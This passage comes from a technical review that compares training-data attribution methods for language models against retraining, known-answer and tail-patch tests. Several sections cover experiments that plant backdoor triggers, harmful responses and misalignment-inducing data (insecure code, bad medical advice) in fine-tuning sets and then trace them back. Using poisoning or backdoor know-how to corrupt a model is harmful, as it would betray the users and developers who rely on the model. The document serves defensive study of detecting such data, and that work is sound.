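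STRIDE's LDS on the four fine-tuning datasets was 0.24 for Alpaca, 0.16 for Tulu, 0.19 for FLAN and 0.40 for SafeRLHF. It beat AirRep on Alpaca and Tulu but did worse on FLAN and SafeRLHF. These results don't independently confirm the earlier comparison, because the figures for the other methods are identical to those Sun and colleagues published. The comparison also leaves out LoGra's larger setting, which does slightly better than STRIDE on FLAN. The SafeRLHF comparison is especially weak because Dagli and colleagues list only five subsets for it instead of 100.

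### Do these methods still measure similarity?

AirRep still computes a similarity score, the inner product of two text vectors. An ordinary embedding places two texts close together when they resemble each other, but AirRep does so because training on texts like one of them lowered the loss on texts like the other. Its score is therefore a prediction of a causal effect, even though it uses no gradient of the model under study.

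But that prediction can still depend heavily on resemblance. Dagli and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B on web text mixed with copies of mathematics problems. The model memorised most of the problems but not all. AirRep found the copied problem for 90% of the queries the model had memorised and 94% of those it hadn't, so it was matching identical text whether or not that text had taught the model the answer.

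STRIDE is harder to classify. Dagli and colleagues call it a representation-based method and contrast it with gradient methods, but its formulas are close to those of a gradient method. The paper does not make the following argument, which is derived from its formulas.

Suppose that $a_k$ starts at zero and takes one small gradient step on the subset's examples. Let $\delta$ be the error signal in the output layer. The loss on a query $q$ then falls by an amount proportional to

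$$\sum_{z\in S_k}\sum_s\sum_t\big(B(h_s(q))\cdot B(h_t(z))\big)\,\big(\delta_s(q)\cdot\delta_t(z)\big)$$

This is the output layer's gradient dot product, with the learned features $B(h)$ in place of the hidden states. Unlike hidden-state similarity, STRIDE therefore has an error factor and can distinguish a correct answer from the opposite answer to the same question. In practice the operators take many steps and have other objectives, so the equivalence is approximate.

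STRIDE's operators imitate retraining, but they learn from the subset's text and the frozen model's predictions rather than from retrained models. Dagli and colleagues write that they fit the operators to the results of actual retraining, which would give the scores a causal basis. However, they also write that training the operators requires no retrained checkpoints, and the objectives contain none. AirRep, by contrast, learns from the measured results of retraining.

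### How accurate can gradient methods become?

Recent work on gradient methods has tried to reduce storage while keeping their accuracy. For a model with 32 billion weights, the gradient of one document takes 62 GB. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) compress this to 116 KB in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*.

Their method, EOGP, first splits the curvature correction evenly between query and document by replacing each gradient $g$ with $\tilde g=(G+\lambda I)^{-1/2}g$. The influence score is then an ordinary inner product, $\tilde g_q\cdot\tilde g_z$. They prove that if we can store only $k$ numbers per document and don't know the queries in advance, the best linear choice is to project these corrected gradients onto their first $k$ principal components. "Best" means the smallest squared error for the worst query of a given size, averaged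 over the documents.

Finding those components directly would take too much computation, so EOGP first uses EK-FAC to pick a smaller set of directions and searches within it. It then stores only the sign of each number, plus one average size per layer. For example, $(0.9,-0.2,0.4,-0.5)$ becomes the signs $(+,-,+,-)$ and the size 0.5. With a query vector of $(1,0,2,-1)$, the exact inner product is 2.2 and the compressed one is 2.0. A sign takes one bit instead of 16, so the same storage can hold many more directions.

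Heo and colleagues tested EOGP on GPT-2, fine-tuned on WikiText-2, using published losses from models trained on 100 half-size subsets of the data. EOGP had a higher LDS with 96 KB per document than any competing compression method with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC, which needs 162 MB. The team also removed the 50 to 300 text blocks that each method ranked as most influential and retrained with five seeds. Removing the blocks ranked highest by EOGP raised perplexity more than removing those ranked highest by the other compression methods.

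All of these are parameter-space methods, so the tests don't compare the families. The tests show that storing gradients is less of an obstacle than it once was, although similarity methods still need much less storage. AirRep's 384 numbers take less than 1 KB at 16 bits each. For the 32-billion-weight model, EOGP also needs 481 GB of matrices that all documents share, and each document still requires a backward pass.

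No method in the two comparison tables above has an average LDS higher than 0.26. But MAGIC's predictions are almost perfect when all the randomness in training is fixed, so low scores elsewhere don't mean that the effect of data is inherently unpredictable. They reflect some mixture of retraining noise, errors in the methods and data effects that aren't additive.

MAGIC's accuracy isn't directly comparable with the other figures, because most LDS evaluations use new seeds. An external embedding model could not match MAGIC on the same task, because embeddings contain no information about the seed or batch order and so cannot predict the part of a document's effect that depends on them. Gradients can in principle capture that part, but only for someone who controls the training run and can differentiate through it.

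### Removing the data behind a behaviour

The LDS measures the loss on single responses, but developers often have broader questions, such as which training data made a model malicious. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested both families on this problem by removing data and retraining.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets known to cause misaligned behaviour outside their subject: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and arithmetic problems with wrong solutions. Each dataset was half harmful and half benign. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how "evil" its responses were from 0 to 100.

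An ordinary influence function needs a specific response as its query, and for this they averaged the gradients of the five most evil responses from the fine-tuned model. Concept Influence instead uses a concept vector $v$, a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait. With $a(q)$ for the activations on a test input, the score is

$$\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(q)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)$$

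This is still a parameter-space method, but its target is the trait instead of the wording of a response.

Kowal and colleagues also derived two shortcuts that need no gradients. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, do the same for a matrix that describes how a weight change for one text affects the activations on another, and then approximate the remaining gradient by a difference in activations. The result is called projection difference:

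$$v\cdot\big(a(z)-a(z')\big)$$

Here $z'$ is the training prompt with the model's own response. The score is high when the training response is much more evil than what the model would have written. The vector filter drops the second term, leaving $v\cdot a(z)$. These are representation-space methods, and the derivation doesn't bound how much they can differ from the original score.

| Method | Gradients | Query | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
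|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Yes | Five responses | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Yes | Concept vector | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | No | Concept vector | 142 |
| Vector filter | No | Concept vector | 57 |

The times for the two gradient methods leave out the curvature calculation, so the real difference is larger.

Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Its advantage over the ordinary influence function must come from the query and has little to do with the choice of family, since both methods use gradients. A better test of the families is to compare Concept Influence with the vector filter, which uses the same concept vector without gradients.

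The result of that comparison depended on the training data. On the medical advice and political opinions, both shortcuts beat the ordinary influence function and were competitive overall. On the arithmetic mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference became less reliable than the influence methods. This is likely because a wrong sum shows no sign of evil, so a method that measures resemblance to that trait has nothing to detect, even though training on the example can still change the model's behaviour.

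The results were less clear for a second trait and a second model. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, projection difference did best on the opinions and medical data. For both traits in Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary influence function did worse than the methods that use a concept vector.

A small part of the data can cause much of the behaviour. Training on the 10–20% of examples ranked most harmful could produce a more evil model than training on the whole mixture. With the insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on all the data and roughly ten times higher after training on the selected examples.

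Kowal and colleagues then tried the methods on OASST1, a real dataset of conversations with an assistant. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67, and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result. When the model was trained on only the 5% of the data this filter ranked safest, it again scored 67 on MT-Bench, and its evil score was 0.8. Toxic conversations, unlike the arithmetic mistakes, probably resemble the trait, which would explain why a method without gradients was enough. The differences in evil score are also small on a scale of 100.

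### Does low agreement mean different accuracy?

Some evidence suggests that parameter-space methods that rank documents differently also differ in how well they predict retraining. Heo and colleagues compared 28 versions of gradient attribution on GPT-2, including 25 compressed ones, and measured how closely each matched the ranking from uncompressed EK-FAC. Versions that matched it more closely tended to have a higher LDS, with a correlation of 0.95 for agreement on the top 20 documents and 0.84 for agreement on the whole ranking.

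This result applies to methods that approximate roughly the same quantity. EK-FAC was among the most accurate methods in the test, so compressed versions that differed more from it had probably lost more information. A method from the other family may disagree with EK-FAC because it uses different information, which is not necessarily worse.

Simple arithmetic shows how little agreement can tell us at current levels of accuracy. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the Pearson correlations between two methods' predictions and the actual results for one query. The correlation between the two sets of predictions must then satisfy

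$$r_{12}\;\ge\;r_1r_2-\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If both methods' predictions had a correlation of 0.26 with the retraining results, which is AirRep's average LDS, their correlation with each other could be as low as −0.86. Two equally accurate methods could therefore strongly disagree. Replacing the minus sign in the formula with a plus gives the highest possible correlation between the methods. For methods with LDS values of 0.26 and 0.18, it is above 0.99, so methods of different accuracy could agree almost completely. Two equally accurate methods are guaranteed to correlate positively with each other only if both have an LDS above 0.71.

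The negligible correlation that Schoenegger and Roth found between gradients and embeddings is therefore compatible with either family being more accurate, or with both being equally accurate. In the removal experiments on film reviews with BERT, the two families performed equally despite agreeing only modestly.

The results did differ in Kowal and colleagues' experiments. Concept Influence and the ordinary influence function belong to the same family, but their scores had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, and Concept Influence did better after retraining. Concept Influence also usually agreed more closely with the two gradient-free methods than the ordinary influence function did. The choice of query thus affected the ranking at least as much as the choice between gradients and activations.

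A difference in LDS may also have no practical consequence. On FLAN, TF-IDF has an LDS of 0.03 and AirRep has 0.21. Dagli and colleagues used each method to choose 1,000 training examples for each of the 66 tasks, then fine-tuned a new model on them. The average F1 score was 49.5 with TF-IDF and 49.7 with AirRep, compared with 49.9 with LoGra and 43.0 with random selection.

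## Can known answers or practical tasks replace retraining?

Tests with known answers can replace retraining for checking whether an attribution method finds the documents that state a fact or show a certain behaviour, but not for measuring causal effect. In several experiments, the method that found more of the known documents chose documents whose removal changed the model less. Practical tasks such as filtering toxic data can't replace retraining either, because the best method varies from task to task and simple baselines often do just as well.

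### Planting documents with a known role

In known-answer tests, researchers add documents with a known role to the training data. The documents might state invented facts, give harmful answers or contain a backdoor trigger, which is a secret phrase that sets off unusual behaviour. Once the trained model repeats the fact or shows the behaviour, an attribution method ranks the training documents by their estimated influence on that output. The researchers then check how many of the planted documents rank near the top. One trained model is enough to test any number of methods.

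Recall@k is the share of relevant documents ranked in the top $k$. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, and its average over queries is the mean reciprocal rank. Suppose four documents state a fact and a method ranks them 2nd, 5th, 9th and 300th. Recall@10 is then 0.75 and the reciprocal rank is 0.5. Some papers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which reflects the whole ranking. The AUPRC of a random ranking is about equal to the share of relevant documents in the pool.

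The approach comes from fact tracing, which *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek et al., 2022) introduced. Its dataset, FTRACE-TREX, has 31,479 fill-in-the-blank facts and about 1.56 million training examples, with labels showing which examples state each fact. Because the facts are real, a pretrained model may already have learned some of them.

### Invented facts in CATT

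Yu and colleagues avoid that problem in CATT by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on facts that appear nowhere else. One task, Function Bindings, adds new words to the model's vocabulary and teaches it constant functions, such as f2, which always returns v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, which are 109 to 170 words long and come in seven genres, such as tutorials and annotated test files. The query is "The output of f2(67) is", a phrasing none of the documents uses.

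The other task, Rule Routings, teaches rules for sorting objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. For example, a rule might send a suitcase with a red strap to Birch, whatever its other properties. The query is about a "valise" with a new combination of properties, and the word "valise" does not appear in the training documents.

Yu and colleagues vary the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. In a second version of Function Bindings, they also add one distractor for every fact document. Each distractor uses the query's wording but describes another function, for example "The output of g2(31) is v2".

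The table shows recall@N for 50 facts, where $N$ is the number of documents per fact. Random rankings would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. The last two columns are averages over different values of $N$.

| Method | Functions, 1 document | Functions, 50 documents | Functions with distractors | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
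| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| RepSim | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

TRAK drops from 0.88 to 0.07 mostly because its random projection is small. The version with a larger projection still finds half of the documents. The drop in recall between the first two columns could also partly reflect less training on each document, not just more redundancy. Every model runs for about 1,000 steps, so it trains on each document 200 times when there is one per fact but only four times when there are 50.

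Yu and colleagues conclude that the number of facts matters less than redundancy or distractors. EK-FAC is an exception, since its recall on Function Bindings fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts rose from 50 to 100, with ten documents per fact.

BM25 does well because each function's name appears only in the documents about that function. Its high recall shows that a word search can solve the task, but it doesn't measure what the model learned from each document.

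RepSim does badly on Function Bindings, probably because it compares only the last token of each text. The last token of a tutorial may carry little information about which function the tutorial describes. When distractors were added, RepSim ranked a fact's distractors above its real documents every time. But on Rule Routings with 50 documents per rule, RepSim had a recall of 0.29, compared with 0.12 for EK-FAC, the best of the gradient methods in their standard form.

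The models limit how far these results apply. With five documents per rule, they chose the right queue only 76% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so some low scores on Rule Routings may come from rules the model hadn't learned. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, from 49.5% to between 20% and 34% in the three models Yu and colleagues tested on it, so these are not typical language models.

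### Finding the evidence inside a document

Gradient methods improve greatly with two changes to how they score a document. One is to use log-odds gradients, which remove the factor that shrinks the gradient of tokens the model already predicts well. The other is to average only the ten highest token scores in each document. The table shows average recall for different combinations:

| Token gradients and how they combine | Dot product: functions | With distractors | Rules | EK-FAC: functions | With distractors | Rules |
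|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, mean | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Cross-entropy, top ten | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Log-odds, mean | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Log-odds, sum | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Log-odds, top ten | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six gradient methods and all three tasks. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a few tokens hold the evidence, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it.

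The table suggests a simpler explanation for much of the gain. Without distractors, log-odds gradients are enough for almost perfect recall on Function Bindings. With distractors, most of the remaining gain comes from summing the token scores instead of averaging them. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a fact document about 240, so averaging favours the distractor. Choosing the top ten tokens also removes this length bias, and it clearly helps further on Rule Routings, where all the documents have similar lengths.

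RepSim has no token scores to select from, so these changes can't improve it. CATT doesn't include versions of RepSim that mean-pool hidden states or compare them token by token, so it tests last-token similarity, not representation-space methods in general.

### Harmful examples and backdoors

In other tests, hidden-state similarity finds the planted documents almost perfectly and gradient methods fail. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared RepSim with a gradient dot product and two influence functions, DataInf and LiSSA (an iterative solver). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on small datasets. For each query, the correct answers were the training examples of the same kind.

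The table gives results for Llama-2-7B. "First" is how often the top-ranked example was of the right kind. "Coverage" is the share of the top $c$ examples that were of the right kind, where $c$ is the number of such examples in the data. The gradient columns show the best of the three methods in each case.

| Test | RepSim, first | Gradients, first | RepSim, coverage | Gradients, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
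| 20 harmful examples among 250 | 97.7% | 7.3% | 51.3% | 14.3% |
| Emotion of a sentence, 5 classes | 88.5% | 33.2% | 48.0% | 27.5% |
| Sentence transformations, 10 classes | 100% | 39.0% | 98.3% | 24.4% |
| Arithmetic problems, 10 classes | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 85.2% |
| Five backdoor triggers | 100% | 42.6% | 91.3% | 26.9% |

The paper's claim that RepSim identifies nearly 100% of harmful data in all settings holds only for the top-ranked example. On Mistral, with 20 harmful examples among 250, RepSim's coverage was 16.1%, compared with 10.8% for the best gradient method and 8% by chance.

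The comparison also leaves out EK-FAC and gradient cosine, so it does not test the strongest gradient methods available. LiSSA's curvature correction had almost no effect on Mistral, where LiSSA and the plain dot product differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on every measure.

Li and colleagues argue that influence functions fail partly because changes in a model's weights don't necessarily correspond to changes in its behaviour. Retrieving examples of the right class doesn't test this claim, because it doesn't measure what each example did to the model. The harmful examples clearly matter as a group, since Llama-2-7B complied with about 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the mixed data, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning on benign data alone. But we don't know which of the 20 examples mattered most.

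#### Adding gradients to hidden states

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, propose a method called Representation Gradient Tracing, or RepT. It combines the hidden state $H$ at the last token of the prompt with the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response. RepT joins the two vectors end to end and compares texts by cosine similarity. Before dividing by length, the score is

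$$H(q)\cdot H(z)+g(q)\cdot g(z)$$

RepT therefore adds the similarity between activations to the similarity between error signals, while comparing parameter gradients multiplies them. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but the difference can change whether a document counts as support or as harmful. In the earlier tomato example, the two similarities were 0.9 and −0.5, and their negative product marked the document with the opposite answer as harmful. If the two parts of RepT had these values, their sum would be 0.4, and the document would count as support.

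The tests used three fine-tuned models and four kinds of planted data. The table shows AUPRC for Llama-2-7B:

| Planted examples | Share of training data | RepT | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5% | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Backdoor trigger | 5% | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Silver's symbol changed from Ag to Na | 10% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Canada replaced with Korea | 10% | 0.96 | 0.54 |

RepT's results were similar on the other two models, with an AUPRC of at least 0.93 in every case. However, the comparison includes neither BM25 nor plain RepSim. A keyword search for "Na" might find most of the false statements about silver, and RepSim had already done very well on harmful examples and backdoors. In a separate test on harmful examples, hidden states and their gradients together did better than either alone, which suggests that the gradients help, at least on that task.

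### Filtering data that includes refusals

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution on three practical tasks: filtering toxic examples, tracing facts and selecting training data. No method was consistently best, and results depended heavily on the other documents in the data.

For the filtering task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They then made the task harder by adding 66 to 121 safe refusals to toxic requests. The table shows average AUPRC for Llama-3.1-8B and for Wildguard, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text:

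| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Wildguard | 0.83 | 0.82 |

RepSim's near-perfect score seems to have come largely from detecting toxic subjects. When the data included safe examples on the same subjects, RepSim often failed to distinguish them from unsafe ones. In the harmful-data tests by Li and colleagues, the harmless examples were ordinary instructions, such as how to recycle paper, so detecting the subject may have been enough to identify the harmful examples there too.

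Gradient methods can in principle distinguish opposite responses to the same request, but their scores also fell. RepSim stayed ahead on both Llama models, while LESS was slightly ahead on Pythia-1B (0.52 compared with 0.50). Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are sensitive to similar style even when the intent differs.

The filtering task also differs from attribution in its queries, which were prompts with unsafe reference responses from the benchmark datasets. When Jiao and colleagues instead used unsafe responses that Pythia-1B had actually produced, the gradient methods did no better than chance on two of the three datasets. On one of them, the AUPRC of LESS fell from 1.00 to 0.002. Explaining a model's own output requires using that output as the query, so good filtering results may not carry over to attribution.

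### Is a class easier to find than a fact?

It is probably easier to use hidden states to recognise a class of examples than to find the few documents behind one fact. Harmful requests, arithmetic problems of one type and texts with the same trigger are each classes whose members share a feature that can affect the representation of the whole text. In CATT's Function Bindings, documents about different functions share the same genres and subject, and differ mainly in which function and value they name. RepSim almost always ranked the right class first in the tests by Li and colleagues, but found only about a tenth of the right documents in CATT.

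But the benchmarks differ in other ways, such as document length, and *DATE-LM* suggests that resemblance to the query also matters. In one of its tests, each query from FTRACE had ten supporting examples in a pool of 6,708. RepSim's recall@50 was 0.45 on Llama-3.2-1B and 0.37 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.17 and 0.26 for the best gradient method on each. These queries were about single facts, but the supporting examples often used similar words, which also explains why BM25 had by far the highest recall, at about 0.86.

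Jiao and colleagues built a second fact-tracing test to make word matching less useful. They took 20 entities that were the answers to factual questions and replaced each with a wrong answer in half of its training examples. For example, some statements about Canada named Italy instead. The queries were new questions to which the model consistently gave the planted wrong answer.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
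|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| RepSim | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| LESS | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

These values are recall@50, so even a perfect ranking might not reach 1. Each replacement occurs in about 62 training examples on average, and the top 50 can contain at most 81% of 62 examples.

BM25 lost its advantage, and gradient cosine matched or beat RepSim on all three models. The paper presents this as a fairer test of fact tracing, but it is closer to a class test. An example that changes a cheese's country of origin from Italy to Canada counts as a source for a wrong answer about where someone died, as long as that answer makes the same change. The test therefore shows whether a method can find a pattern of errors, not whether it can find the document that states a particular fact.

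### Selecting training data

The third task in *DATE-LM* doesn't need known answers. Researchers train a model on the examples each method selects and compare benchmark scores. For pretraining, Jiao and colleagues selected 100,000 of a million web documents and used them to continue training a model with one billion weights. At the later of two checkpoints, average accuracy on seven tests was 49.8% with random selection, 50.2% with RepSim, and 50.3% with either BM25 or gradient cosine. Repeating a run with a different seed changed the average by up to 0.1 points, so RepSim, BM25 and gradient cosine are practically equal.

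A classifier that picks educational web pages did best, at 50.6%. Including the selection step, it needed 1.07 times the compute of random selection, compared with 11 times for gradient cosine.

For fine-tuning, they selected 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples to improve Llama-3.1-8B on one target test at a time:

| Selection | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
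| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| RepSim | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ (weighted average of hidden states) | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

LESS was slightly worse than random selection on all three tests, although Xia and colleagues had reported clear gains from it on MMLU and BBH with Llama-2-7B. The two experiments used different models and data, and Jiao and colleagues took gradients from one checkpoint instead of several. A practical task can therefore show which method works in one setting, but it provides little evidence about how accurate the method's attribution scores are in general.

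### Does better retrieval mean a larger effect?

Jiao and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both tested whether removing the documents selected by the method with the highest recall changes the model most, and often it did not. This suggests that retrieval is not a good substitute for retraining.

Jiao and colleagues removed the ten training examples per entity that each method ranked highest in their test with replaced answers, then retrained the model. The table compares recall@50 on Llama-3.1-8B with how often the retrained model still gave the planted wrong answer:

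| Method | Recall@50 | Wrong answers after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.63 | 1% |
| RepSim | 0.63 | 20% |
| LESS | 0.49 | 23% |
| BM25 | 0.31 | 27% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.23 | 33% |

The order is roughly as expected, but RepSim and gradient cosine have the same recall and very different effects. On Llama-3.2-1B, RepSim had more than twice BM25's recall, yet removing its examples left the model giving the wrong answer 28% of the time, compared with 22% after removing BM25's. Some mismatch is possible even if every planted example has the same effect, because recall@50 covers the top 50 examples and only ten were removed.

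The mismatch was larger on FTRACE. On Llama-3.1-8B, LESS found 4% of the supporting examples and BM25 found 87%. The model answered 29% of the questions correctly after LESS's top ten examples were removed, and 39% after BM25's were removed.

The results on the toxic data are similar. RepSim had a higher average AUPRC than LESS on both Llama models without refusals. But when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's 30 top-ranked examples and retrained, the model gave fewer harmful answers after removing LESS's examples than after removing RepSim's, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The size of these differences is uncertain. On one dataset, removing RepSim's examples seemed to increase harmful answers from 60% to 74%, which may be retraining noise.

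#### Removing every document that states a fact

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million weights, on FTRACE-TREX and chose 50 facts it had learned during fine-tuning. Of the training examples, 11,522 were labelled as stating one of these facts. They removed either those examples or an equal number chosen by an attribution method, then retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the 50 facts fell.

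| Examples removed | Share of labelled examples removed | Fall on the 50 facts (points) | Fall on similar facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled examples | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| Gradient dot product, standard | 8% | 7 | 3 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds | 17% | 22 | 8 |
| TRAK, standard | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 17% | 30 | 11 |
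| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 | 15 |

Removing every labelled example lowered accuracy by only 9 points. The retrained model still answered more than three-quarters of the questions correctly, so the labelled examples can't have been its only source of the answers. The labels may have missed some examples that state the facts, or the model may have inferred the answers from related examples. This is redundancy again, but here even removing the whole known group leaves other sources.

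EK-FAC with log-odds gradients removed only 27% of the labelled examples but had almost five times the effect. The "similar facts" in the last column are other facts about the same relation, such as place of birth. The model's accuracy on these facts also fell, which suggests that EK-FAC also found examples that teach it how to answer that type of question. A retrieval test would count those examples as mistakes.

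Park and colleagues had already seen this pattern on the same dataset. BM25 found many more of the labelled examples than TRAK, but removing the examples TRAK selected lowered accuracy more than removing those BM25 selected.

Retrieval scores were still useful for comparing gradient methods. In the table, gradient methods that removed more of the labelled examples generally caused a larger fall in accuracy, and the log-odds change improved both measures for all three. This relationship doesn't hold when BM25 is included, because BM25 can find a labelled example from its wording even if the model learned little from it. Yu and colleagues didn't include a representation-space method in this experiment.

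#### Are the known answers correct in CATT?

CATT's facts are invented, so the model can learn that f2 returns v2 only from CATT's own documents. But other documents might still make the answer more likely. When Yu and colleagues inspected some retrained models, every error on Function Bindings was a function's name in place of a value. Documents about other functions could help prevent such errors by teaching the model what kind of word comes next.

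A distractor such as "The output of g2(31) is v2" might have an even more direct effect. It has the same format as the query and ends in the same answer, so training on it could also raise the probability of v2 for f2. CATT treats ranking this distractor highly as a mistake. That is right if the aim is to find documents that state the fact, but one would have to retrain without the distractor to tell whether it influenced the model's answer.

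Retraining once without the whole planted group is a practical compromise that shows whether the group matters at all. It also requires a comparison model retrained on all the data. Yu and colleagues found that such models answered only 86% of the 50 facts correctly, while the original model had answered all of them. Without that comparison, they would have mistaken the 14-point difference for an effect of removing documents.

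## What can be checked when there is neither retraining nor a known answer?

For a model too large to retrain, we can check whether the documents a method retrieves raise the query's probability when the model trains on them once more. We can also check whether the method gives consistent results and whether it predicts the effects of retraining a smaller model. None of these checks shows how the large model would have answered if a document had been missing from its training data. Relying on the scores without these checks isn't safe either. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data.

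### One more training step

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced the tail-patch test because retraining is not feasible at the scale of pretraining. For one query, it works like this:

1. Take the ten documents that an attribution method ranks highest.
2. Load the final checkpoint and record the probability of the response.
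3. Take one training step on the first document alone, with the original pretraining settings, and record the probability again.
4. Go back to the final checkpoint and do the same for each of the other nine documents.
5. Average the ten changes.

They ran this on a model with eight billion weights and 5,415 factual queries, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", with "USA" as the response. The methods searched either 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts or all 365 million passages of C4, the web corpus used for pretraining. The table compares how well each method found text that states the fact (mean reciprocal rank, MRR) with the average rise in the response's probability, in percentage points:

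| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Gecko embeddings | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 2.11 |

BM25 and the embeddings were better at finding the fact, but the documents from TrackStar and gradient cosine raised the probability more. Even sentences labelled as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52 points on Wikipedia, less than the documents from TrackStar did. The removal experiments in the previous section showed the same difference between finding a fact and affecting the model.

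The tail-patch test measures the effect of adding a document at the end of training, whereas leave-one-out measures the effect of training without it. Like gradient scores from the final checkpoint, the tail-patch test therefore gives low scores to documents the model has already learned well, and it can give a high score to a document the model has never seen.

### Why the test favours gradients

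The derivation of TracIn showed that a plain gradient step on a document lowers the query's loss, to first order, by the step size $\eta$ times the gradient dot product. The query's log-probability is its negative loss, so the log-probability rises by the same amount. As long as the approximation holds, the ten documents with the highest dot products must have the highest average score of any ten. Hidden-state similarity can do well only to the extent that it picks documents with high dot products.

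The test is also biased against other parameter-space methods. In the two-weight example from the first section, the influence function ranked document A first, but document B had a dot product three times as large. B would therefore do better on the test, even if removing A from the training data would have done more damage.

The plain dot product's poor results in the table seem to contradict this. They also surprised Chang and colleagues, who expected normalising gradients to lower the tail-patch score because it moves documents with large effects down the ranking. They attribute the result to normalisation removing noise.

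Random projection is a likely source of that noise. They compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, so the dot product of two gradients has a typical error of about $1/\sqrt{65{,}536}$, or 1/256, of the product of their lengths. Among 365 million passages, some with very long gradients will therefore score highly by chance. Without normalisation, the search did often return long, irrelevant passages.

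#### Adaptive optimisers and larger steps

The training step was not a plain gradient step either. The model's optimiser, Adafactor, divides each entry of the gradient by the square root of $V$, a running estimate of that entry's average squared size. If $V$ stays fixed during the step, the change in log-probability becomes approximately

$$\eta\sum_j\frac{\nabla_j\ell(q)\,\nabla_j\ell(z)}{\sqrt{V_j}}$$

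With an adaptive optimiser, the test favours a rescaled dot product, which is still a parameter-space score. Many training runs also cap the length of the gradient. If every document reaches the cap, the step no longer depends on gradient length, and with a plain optimiser the test favours the gradient cosine. Adaptive optimisers and caps therefore change which gradient score the test favours, but they don't give hidden-state similarity an advantage.

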